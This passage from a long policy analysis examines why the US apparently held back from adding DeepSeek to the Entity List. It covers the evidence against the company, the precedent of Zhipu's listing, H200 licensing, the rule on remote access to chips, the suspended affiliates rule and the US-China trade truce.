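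| DeepSeek tried to get chips through shell companies | Yes | Nothing about the companies | The same State Department official |
| DeepSeek obtained H100s after the ban | Yes | An analytics firm's estimate, which Nvidia's account contradicts | Three unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwells in China | Yes | Nothing beyond press reports | One unnamed administration official |
| DeepSeek distilled American models | Arguable | Statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, with some figures | The companies, by name |

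The shell-company claim is the easiest one to use in support of a listing. The official would not say whether the scheme had worked, but that hardly matters for a listing, because even a failed attempt to evade export controls points to a risk of breaking them.

Military support would also be enough, if DeepSeek itself gave it. The regulation concerns what the company has been involved in, so an army unit's decision to download a model is poor evidence against the company that published it. The government could reply that DeepSeek knows by now who uses its models and still publishes them. The test is broad enough for a committee to accept that argument, but the committee would have to explain why it considered publishing a free model, which American companies also do, an act against American interests.

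Listing DeepSeek for distillation alone would require a broader reading of the regulation's test than listing it over chips. Distillation resembles none of the regulation's five examples, and the accusers allege that DeepSeek broke terms of service. The committee could still decide that copying American AI on a large scale harms national security, and the Kratsios memo of April 2026 suggests that the White House might support that decision.

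The House committee's remaining complaints have even less to do with exports. It objected that DeepSeek censors answers on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. Moolenaar's letter also cited a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. CrowdStrike could not establish why. The censorship and the flawed code are reasons for Americans to be wary of using DeepSeek, but refusing to sell it American goods would not fix either problem.

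The reported vote took place in 2025, so neither the Blackwell statement of February 2026 nor the complaints OpenAI and Anthropic made that month can have influenced it. Of the claims that were public by the end of 2025, those about shell companies and services to PLA institutions best fit the test. Both come from one person whom Reuters did not name.

The End-User Review Committee may still have had a strong case, because its members can read intelligence that the public cannot. But the public evidence is thin, so another possible explanation for the delay is that someone at Commerce doubted the evidence was good enough to publish. Reuters' sources do not mention any such doubt, and if they are right about the vote, a majority of the departments voting thought the evidence was sufficient.

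## What listing did to Zhipu AI, and what it would mean for DeepSeek

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, has been on the Entity List since 16 January 2025. Like DeepSeek, it develops general-purpose large language models and publishes the weights of many of them, so its experience is the closest available guide to how a listing would affect DeepSeek. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the US government had already barred both companies from buying the best American chips.

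### The terms of the Zhipu listing

BIS listed ten companies in the Zhipu group, all on the grounds that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). BIS did not name any military customer, contract or project.

Commerce probably didn't hold back DeepSeek's listing for lack of publishable evidence. When BIS listed Zhipu, it published only an assertion about the company, and it could have described DeepSeek in the same words. However, the Biden administration listed Zhipu in its last week in office, and its successor may want a fuller case.

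Suppliers now need a licence to send the ten companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Goods already on their way to a port of export when the rule took effect needed no new licence if they were exported by 18 February. The entries carry no footnote applying the foreign direct product rule, so Zhipu can still buy many foreign-made goods that a company like Huawei can't. The missing footnote makes little difference for advanced AI chips, because a separate version of that rule covers them for buyers everywhere.

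### How Zhipu has fared

The day before the listing took effect, Zhipu said in a statement translated by Geopolitechs that the decision had no factual basis and would "not materially affect our business", because the company itself had all the core technology for large models. Zhipu was making a forecast, and it had customers and investors to reassure. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and to work with foreign partners.

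Zhipu survived being put on the Entity List. It released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, in July 2025. In January 2026 it went public in Hong Kong, raising more than $500 million, and released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei processors. It released GLM-5 the following month.

So a listing need not stop a Chinese AI company from training models or raising money. How much the listing hurt Zhipu is much harder to say, because nobody knows how it would have done otherwise. TechCentral (2025) noted that earlier export bans already limited Zhipu's access to the best chips. If Zhipu's models suffered from a lack of computing power in 2025, the main cause may have been rules that also applied to its unlisted rivals. TechCentral also reported that Zhipu had raised about $410 million in December 2024. That gave it reserves, but because it came before the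 listing, it doesn't show how investors viewed the company afterward.

The timing makes the comparison even less reliable. DeepSeek released R1 four days after BIS listed Zhipu, and investors became much keener on Chinese AI companies. Zhipu may have gained more from that enthusiasm than it lost from the listing.

Comparing Zhipu with unlisted Chinese laboratories doesn't isolate the effect of the listing. Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and MLex linked the listing to the company's closeness to the Chinese government. That closeness may also bring it public contracts and state investment. If Zhipu did as well as its rivals, the listing might have been harmless, or it might have cancelled out that advantage.

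### Nvidia chips bought under licence

For DeepSeek, the most obvious loss from a listing would be the chance to buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI chip. Until January 2026 that chance barely existed, because BIS applied a presumption of denial to H200 sales to any company in China. BIS then moved the H200 and chips of similar strength to case-by-case review in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January.

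The exporter must show that the United States has enough supply for the sale not to delay American orders, and a 50 percent cap limits the volume going to China. The exporter must also check customers to prevent restricted parties from using the chips remotely, and the end-user controls must not forbid the sale, according to the Federal Register text. Chips sold this way apparently must also enter the United States first and incur a 25 percent tariff, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue.

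The Entity List is one of those end-user controls. If BIS listed DeepSeek on the usual terms, it would again presume denial for applications to sell H200s to DeepSeek, but not for applications to sell them to Alibaba or Tencent. The reported hold therefore became more valuable to DeepSeek in January 2026, some time after the committee's reported vote.

By April 2025 US officials had prepared new curbs on the weaker H20, but the White House put them on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a million-dollar-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. One source said Nvidia had promised to invest in American data centres. The government imposed a licence requirement later that month anyway, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. The H20 is below the performance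 limits in the January 2026 rule, so BIS presumably reviews it case by case as well.

The US had already held back a finished restriction on China in the H20 episode, and the explanations people gave had little to do with diplomacy. One was the promised investment, and a third person blamed delays partly on a lack of staff at BIS. Both may also be relevant to DeepSeek, although Nvidia had far more to lose from the H20 curbs than from losing DeepSeek as a customer.

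#### Beijing's permission

DeepSeek also needs permission from its own government, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. Reuters reported in January 2026 that two ministries had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (*China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips*, The Standard). The state planning agency was still working out the conditions. Huang said Nvidia had not heard about the approval for the other three companies.

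Six months later DeepSeek was apparently still waiting. In July, Chinese officials told it and other companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training models without giving up on self-sufficiency.

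The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

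#### How many chips actually moved

The United States approved far more chips than China took. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 list licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. BIS granted the licences within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

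These numbers make the reported decision to hold off listing DeepSeek look less like a special favour. Commerce approved sales of these chips even to some companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

But a licence does not guarantee that chips will be shipped. In February, Nvidia had not accepted the customer checks that the US wanted for sales to ByteDance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal". Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*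 (2026).

For now, a listing would take away DeepSeek's right to apply for chips that Nvidia isn't shipping. If sales resume, that right could let DeepSeek obtain tens of thousands of them.

### Chips DeepSeek already has

A listing would not oblige DeepSeek to give up or switch off any chip. The licence requirement applies to exporting, re-exporting or transferring an item, not to a company running its own machines. Any chips DeepSeek obtained illegally are a problem with or without a listing.

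Keeping the machines running would be harder. A replacement board or network switch from an American maker would need a licence, even if a dealer in Shanghai sold it. On a plain reading, chips that DeepSeek took over from the hedge fund High-Flyer would also need one if High-Flyer stayed off the list. These restrictions would do little harm in the first month but more each year, as parts fail and the hardware falls further behind.

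### Huawei chips

The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 but still sells to Chinese customers. Zhipu's image model suggests that a listed developer can buy enough Ascend chips for at least some training.

American law could restrict Huawei's sales to DeepSeek. BIS announced the listing of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, on the same day as Zhipu's. Malay Mail (2025) reported that a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B matched one Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A Huawei processor containing such a chip could be subject to the EAR, and Huawei would then need a licence to supply it to DeepSeek if DeepSeek were listed. Huawei probably wouldn't apply for one, and BIS probably wouldn't find out about every sale.

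The practical limit on this supply is how many good chips Huawei can make. If DeepSeek lost access to Nvidia while its rivals kept theirs, it would want more Huawei chips while others needed fewer. Beijing might well help DeepSeek get them, because it is already trying to move Chinese companies onto Chinese hardware.

### Computing power rented abroad

For years Chinese companies could lawfully rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, a Malaysian company could buy restricted chips and rent them to DeepSeek without DeepSeek receiving an export.

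DeepSeek would need a licence to put chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, because the requirement covers companies headquartered in China wherever the chips go. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, dates this requirement to November 2023, and BIS (2026) confirmed in May that it was still in force. When BIS relaxed the H200 rules, it kept a presumption of denial for sales to these companies outside China, so an unlisted DeepSeek has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than in Kuala Lumpur.

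#### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 19 November, narrowed the rental route. It restricts the chips rather than renting itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

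The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An operator that bought them for local customers may need a licence to switch them to a Chinese one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This exemption helps ByteDance or Alibaba but not a company that rents chips to train language models.

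The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. A data centre could therefore supply Chinese companies with up to 757 H200s without reaching the threshold.

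Running day and night, 757 H200s could train DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek says the training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, and an H200 is at least as fast as an H800. Leading models now take far more computing power than V3 did, so the threshold would slow DeepSeek's largest training runs but would not stop it from running useful experiments or serving users.

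DeepSeek might try to rent 700 chips in each of several places. BIS anticipated this and adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and copy data. Unlinked sites seem to count separately. But training one large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so chips split across unlinked sites would be much less useful for it.

The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. These reports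 are early and second-hand, but they suggest that suppliers are pulling back further than the rule requires.

One gap remains because the rule covers only exports and movements abroad, not chips that stay in the United States. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in America and use them from China, according to Nanos and colleagues.

#### What it changes for an unlisted company

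The rule depends on where a company is headquartered, so it already applies to DeepSeek. Before November, a listing could have set DeepSeek apart from other Chinese laboratories that rented foreign chips. Now all of them need a licence for large rentals, and a listing would mainly make refusal of that licence more likely.

The rule also suggests that the administration does not avoid every measure Beijing might resent, since it affects far more Chinese companies than a DeepSeek listing would. But the rule names none of them, and Beijing might take greater offence at seeing its most famous AI company on a blacklist.

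The rule's authorship is also odd. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Other parts of the government may have stepped in because Kessler was reluctant to act on China, or because his bureau was too weak to produce the rule.

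### American software, cloud services and published research

DeepSeek would lose some American software if BIS listed it. Suppliers would need a licence to send it commercial programs, private technical documents or custom fixes for its machines. Close help of the kind Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek in 2024 would be especially risky for Nvidia, since technical advice can count as an export of technology.

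BIS has long held that letting a foreigner run a program on an American server is not an export, provided that the user can't download the program and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology, as Wiley explains. By that reasoning, a listed DeepSeek could still use software remotely, for example through an ordinary account for a web-based accounting program. American cloud companies might close its accounts anyway, because BIS treats dealings with listed companies as a red flag and keeping one customer is rarely worth the legal fees.

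The EAR place almost no restrictions on published code and papers. If listed, DeepSeek could still read American research, use the open-source programming tools most AI developers rely on, and download American companies' open-weight models. It could also keep publishing its own. These activities provide much of what an AI laboratory needs, and no decision by the End-User Review Committee would restrict them.

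The less formal losses are harder to estimate. A foreign university might drop a joint project, or a bank might decline DeepSeek's business, even though no rule would require either to do so. Zhipu's flotation suggests that investors in Hong Kong are willing to invest in a company on the Entity List. DeepSeek needs foreign money less anyway after its latest funding round.

### One purchase and one rental

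Suppose DeepSeek wants to use 2,000 H200s. It could buy them for a site in mainland China, or rent them from a Malaysian-owned data centre that has ordered the chips but not yet received them. The 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the threshold in the November rule.

| | DeepSeek unlisted | DeepSeek listed on the usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Buying 2,000 H200s for China | The exporter needs a US licence, which BIS considers case by case. Beijing must also permit the import | The exporter needs a US licence, with a presumption of denial. Beijing's permission makes no difference to that |
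| Renting 2,000 H200s in Malaysia, before 19 November 2026 | No licence for the rental | Doubtful if the supplier knew that the chips were for DeepSeek |
| Renting 2,000 H200s in Malaysia, now | The supplier needs a licence, both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the tenant is Chinese. BIS considers the Chinese tenancy case by case | The supplier needs the same licence and has little chance of getting it |

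DeepSeek could perhaps buy these chips while unlisted, but almost certainly could not if it were listed. Even unlisted, it has to find a willing seller, and because Nvidia has stopped shipping them to China, it may get none either way.

The effect of listing on the rental is less clear, because the Entity List applies to the parties to an export. The data centre's owner would buy and operate the chips, and DeepSeek would never take delivery of them. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 suggest that a tenant who only sends in work over the internet is not receiving an export, but Reuters wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely unless they were on a US blacklist. Both could be right if the blacklist matters when a supplier ships chips intended for DeepSeek's use, but not when DeepSeek rents spare capacity on chips that arrived years ago. The question now hardly matters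 for 2,000 chips, since the supplier needs a licence anyway and BIS would be unlikely to approve a tenant that its own committee had judged a threat.

Listing would matter if DeepSeek rented only 700 chips that were already running in Malaysia. That is below the threshold, so an unlisted DeepSeek can rent them without anyone applying to BIS, as long as the data centre's other Chinese tenants don't push the total above it. A listed DeepSeek could argue from the old opinions that it can do the same. The data centre's owner would have to decide whether to rely on that argument, knowing that BIS can also put data-centre operators on the Entity List.

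## The affiliates rule and the trade truce

In September 2025 a BIS rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to thousands of companies not named on the list. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, and within six weeks the United States had suspended the rule. If officials held back DeepSeek's listing because they feared Beijing's reaction, they probably had this episode in mind.

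### How the rule worked

Before the rule, a listing covered only the company BIS had named and any branch that was legally part of it. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying American goods unless BIS listed it too. So a listed company could set up a new firm and order through it until BIS found that firm and published another rule to add it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, directly or through other firms. The Treasury had long used the same test for its financial sanctions.

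The rule added together the shares of different listed owners, as BIS showed with an example:

- Company A is on the list. It needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. It owns 35 percent of Company C.
- Company B is on the list with milder terms, and owns 15 percent of Company C.
- Company C is not on the list, but its listed owners hold 50 percent between them, so the restrictions apply to it. It gets Company A's terms because they are stricter. It would get the same terms if A held 15 percent and B held 35.
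- Company C owns half of Company D, so the restrictions apply to D as well.

The two listed companies together own only 25 percent of Company D, through their stakes in Company C. The rule still covered D because it treated C as a listed company.

If A and B had together held 49 percent of C, exporters would not have needed a licence because of C's ownership. But BIS warned that a large minority stake, or shared board members, was a red flag that called for more checks. Exporters who were unsure who owned a customer had to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception. They could be liable even for honest mistakes about ownership.

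*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026), a short analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the rule covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025) gives the same number. BIS expected the rule to produce only about 245 extra licence applications a year. The two numbers are compatible because many of the companies may buy little from America, and few exporters apply when BIS is likely to refuse.

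#### What it would mean for DeepSeek

If BIS listed DeepSeek with the affiliates rule in force, the restrictions would also apply to any company in which DeepSeek held at least half the shares. They would apply to a joint venture in which DeepSeek held 30 percent and Zhipu, which is already listed, held 20 percent. They would not apply to the hedge fund High-Flyer, because the rule covers only companies owned by listed companies, and DeepSeek doesn't own the fund. The fund's close ties to DeepSeek would still be a red flag.

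With the rule suspended, DeepSeek could respond to a listing by forming a new company under another name. Suppliers could sell to that company without a licence if DeepSeek was not a party to the deal and no other controls applied, such as those on advanced chips.

BIS also intended the rule to reduce its workload. It wrote that the rule would reduce "piecemeal regulatory activity", meaning the repeated addition of new listings for subsidiaries. Once the rule was suspended, BIS needed those individual listings again, but it published none for the next twelve months.

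### China's countermeasures and the Busan deal

The two countries had already fought one trade war that year. In April 2025 China restricted exports of some rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, in retaliation for Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs. That month it also barred exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities, and put 11 others on its "unreliable entity list". In May the two sides agreed to roll back tariffs that had passed 100 percent, and they later extended the agreement to 10 November.

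Negotiators had made progress in Spain only weeks before BIS issued the affiliates rule. China Daily's *China and US reach basic consensus* blames new American restrictions for "shattering months of relative calm" and describes China's measures as a response to them.

On 9 October China announced what the White House called "expansive new export controls on rare earths and related measures", which applied worldwide. By the time negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, the United States was threatening a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

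Koren and Spicher also treat the October controls as retaliation for the affiliates rule. The timing and the Chinese account both support this reading, but China may well have drafted such wide controls before September and waited for an occasion to use them. In that case, the rule affected the timing of the controls more than their content. BIS's final pre-pause additions to the Entity List took effect on 8 October, the day before China announced its controls, so it is hard to separate Beijing's reaction to the rule from its reaction to American export controls in general.

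Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan at the end of October and approved the terms their negotiators had reached in Kuala Lumpur. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) explicitly described an exchange in which the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for one year and China would suspend its 9 October controls for the same period.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal gives a much longer list of Chinese commitments. China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. It would also suspend or remove its retaliation since March, including the listings of American companies, and buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year. The United States would cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspend measures against Chinese shipping.

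The Bureau of Industry and Security put its part of the truce into law with *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which took effect on 10 November. The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks, during which a temporary general licence allowed some of the trade that the rule would otherwise have restricted.

The suspension applied to every country, although the deal was with China. The law firm Paul, Weiss had expected this from the wording of the fact sheet, as it told clients in *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls “Affiliates” Rule* (2025). Subsidiaries of listed Russian and Iranian companies therefore benefited from a deal over Chinese rare earths.

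When BIS suspended the affiliates rule, it also set the rule to return on 10 November 2026 if officials took no further action. DeepSeek, by contrast, stays off the list unless BIS publishes a rule adding it.

### The truce in 2026

The two governments met often over the next year. Their delegations held talks in Paris on 15 and 16 March, according to China's State Council (2026), and Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May.

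After that visit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a Board of Trade, through which the two governments would manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment, through which they would discuss investment. It also reported that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. China's own summary of the summit did not mention rare earths, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

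Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Fox News that the truce, due to expire on 10 November, would be extended to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom wrote in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives* (2026) that the visit showcased personal diplomacy more than economic breakthroughs.

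The governments also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng opened a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a second session due by the end of November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026). Blacklisting China's best-known AI company between the two sessions would have been awkward.

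Few months in 2026 were convenient for a listing. After their meeting in Washington, the two leaders planned to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November and then at the G20 in Florida. If officials avoid provoking China before each meeting, they can delay a listing all year without ever having decided to wait that long.

BIS filed its extension of the suspension, signed by Kessler, on 5 November. China announced matching extensions on 9 November, as Ma (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. On 24 November, China extended another suspension, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

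| Measure | When its suspension ends |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 10 January 2027 |
| US measures against China's shipping, logistics and shipbuilding industries | 9 January 2027 |
| China's additional 24 percent tariff on American goods | 10 January 2027 |
| China's special port fees on US-linked ships | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | 10 January 2027 |
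| China's restrictions on trade and investment by 11 other American entities | 10 January 2027 |
| Part of China's controls on dual-use exports to the United States | 27 January 2027 |

China keeps considerable control even during a suspension. Anyone who wants to send dual-use goods to one of the 16 entities must still apply for a licence, which the ministry grants if the application meets its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Chinese companies that want to deal with the 11 others must also apply, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Officials in Beijing could therefore retaliate for an American listing by processing applications slowly, without announcing anything.

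### Whether the truce ruled out new listings

None of the published terms stops the United States from adding companies to the Entity List. The White House listed four American actions after Busan, and only the suspension of the affiliates rule concerned the Entity List. MOFCOM's account matches on this point. BIS suspended only the affiliates rule's changes, so existing entries stayed in force and the End-User Review Committee kept its power to add more. BIS could have added DeepSeek on 11 November 2025 without breaking any published term.

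The later texts add no such promise. The White House's account of the May summit does not mention the Entity List. Neither does Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives China's list of results from the September visit. The commerce ministry's ten-point explanation of the September talks, which 李 (2026) reproduced in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, covers coal, passenger flights and financial services but not new listings.

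MOFCOM's account of the Kuala Lumpur talks mentions consensus on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises". That phrase is the most likely place to find any hidden promise, but the ministry did not name the enterprises. One may have been the chipmaker Nexperia, since the White House reported that China would let trade resume from the company's Chinese factories. DeepSeek could in theory have been another, but nothing connects it to the phrase.

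American negotiators may also have given a private assurance, but a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson did not confirm any understanding when a journalist asked about DeepSeek in June 2026. On the public evidence, the United States chose to stop adding companies but was not obliged to.

The administration suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for the suspension of specific Chinese controls, and each side can see whether the other has kept its word. China made no published commitment in exchange for the reported delay in listing DeepSeek, but the administration can end that delay whenever it likes without renegotiating the truce.

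### Other measures held back

The hold on DeepSeek was part of a wider retreat. Koren and Spicher write that Commerce "paused export control actions affecting China" after Busan, though they name only the affiliates rule and the lack of new listings. As a formal part of the truce, the administration also suspended its Section 301 trade measures against China's maritime, logistics and shipbuilding industries, and China suspended its countermeasures in return.

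But the truce did not lead the administration to shelve every measure that China would dislike. Ma reports that Washington kept imposing or proposing restrictions in technology, outbound investment and biotechnology. According to AsiaOne, people familiar with the summit plans expected in September that Trump would keep firm export controls over Xi's objections.

The affiliates rule also weakens the theory that BIS was unable to act. BIS issued this very broad rule eight months into Trump's second term. It then published the suspension on time in November 2025 and the rule relaxing H200 sales in January 2026. The bureau could evidently still make rules during the pause, at least ones that eased controls on China. This fits the testimony that Kessler had been avoiding Chinese listings since late 2025. But suspending an existing rule takes far less work than writing up evidence on more than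 100 companies, so a staff shortage could still explain part of the delay.

### The case for holding off

The administration has not publicly argued that it should leave DeepSeek off the list to protect the truce. But its documents show how badly it wanted Chinese minerals, and Bessent, who led the trade talks, promoted the truce as an achievement.

The truce did not end American manufacturers' dependence on rare earths from China. In November 2025 the White House described China's general licences as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Six months later, according to The Express Tribune, China's April 2025 controls were still tightly restricting exports of some rare earths. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels". An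 official who read those statements could reasonably conclude that China was able to hurt American industry at short notice, and that a listing with mostly symbolic effects wasn't worth the risk.

Delay could also give the United States time to reduce its dependence on China for critical minerals. The Busan fact sheet mentions agreements on these minerals with Malaysia, Thailand and Japan, which might eventually help. Edgard Kagan, a former White House official now at CSIS, told Reuters that Trump believes "the US will get stronger" over time. If Trump is right, the United States can list DeepSeek later, when China has less power to retaliate.

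Officials might also want to keep the threat of listing DeepSeek as leverage, which they would lose once BIS listed the company. The threat may have become more valuable in 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, as China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* explains. But it works only if China knows about it, and no report describes American negotiators raising DeepSeek's listing with China.

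Some Chinese scholars defend restraint on both sides for the sake of stability. Song Guoyou of Fudan University told Global Times that the November extensions build confidence for the next talks. Cheng Dawei of Renmin University called them "an anchor of stability for markets". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials could make the improvement last. All three were speaking about relations in general, and none mentioned DeepSeek.

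### The case against

Koren and Spicher argue that the Entity List loses value when BIS stops adding to it, because the networks that buy restricted goods keep changing. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, then amended the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name. From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names every 35 days on average. Their argument is strong for listing obscure traders but applies less to DeepSeek, which exporters already know, although DeepSeek could also buy through a little-known firm.

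A broader objection is that security controls lose credibility when a government trades them away. In September 2025 BIS wrote that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security. Six weeks later it went back to that standard as part of a deal that also covered soybeans. Either the government accepted a security risk in return for trade concessions, or BIS had exaggerated the risk. Both possibilities make it harder to persuade China, or American exporters, that the next restriction is about security.

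Beijing already treats the rule as open to negotiation. China's commerce ministry welcomed the suspension the day after it began and said the two countries would keep discussing what should happen after the year ended, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). The Chinese experts in Ma's article accuse Washington of using restrictions as bargaining leverage and want it to stop imposing new ones. American critics of the truce would prefer that Washington impose new restrictions and keep them in place.

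For those critics, the worst result is that China learned that retaliation works. AsiaOne reports that some Republicans regard Beijing as an existential threat and distrust Trump's friendly approach. They could cite the autumn of 2025, when China restricted rare earths and the United States suspended a rule that covered thousands of Chinese companies. If the administration then held back DeepSeek's listing too, China's threat was still protecting Chinese companies long after the deal, without further action by Beijing.

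But China also backed down, suspending its new worldwide controls while facing a possible 100 percent tariff, so it may have learned that escalation hurts both sides. A single listing is also a much smaller provocation than a rule covering 20,000 companies. The events of autumn 2025 are good evidence that China will retaliate against a sweeping measure, but weaker evidence that it would cut off rare earths over one company, even a famous one.

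## CXMT and the other companies approved but not listed

If fear of Beijing's reaction kept DeepSeek off the Entity List, it should also explain why more than 100 other companies stayed off it. Most of them are probably unknown outside their own industries. The main exception is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which grew much larger while its listing was pending and which American companies now want as a supplier.

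### What CXMT makes

CXMT is China's top maker of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), as Pan and Dey (2026) reported for Reuters. DRAM is the working memory where a phone, computer or server keeps the data it is using.

AI chips need a faster kind of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor. A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so an AI chip with slow memory spends much of its time idle. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from December 2024, cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

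SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. That month the US introduced a presumption of denial for sales of advanced HBM to China, and used the foreign direct product rule to cover the two Korean firms. Huawei had been getting most of its HBM from Samsung, so it needed a Chinese source.

CXMT is the obvious candidate for listing. In a May 2025 letter, four senators wrote that by some estimates it was only three years behind the leaders in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that it planned to produce HBM3 by early 2026 (Senator Schumer's office, 2025). That December, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that export controls had so far prevented CXMT from making key components for AI chips at scale. CXMT's progress also matters to DeepSeek, because Huawei can't make many good AI chips for it without HBM.

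### How close CXMT has come to a listing

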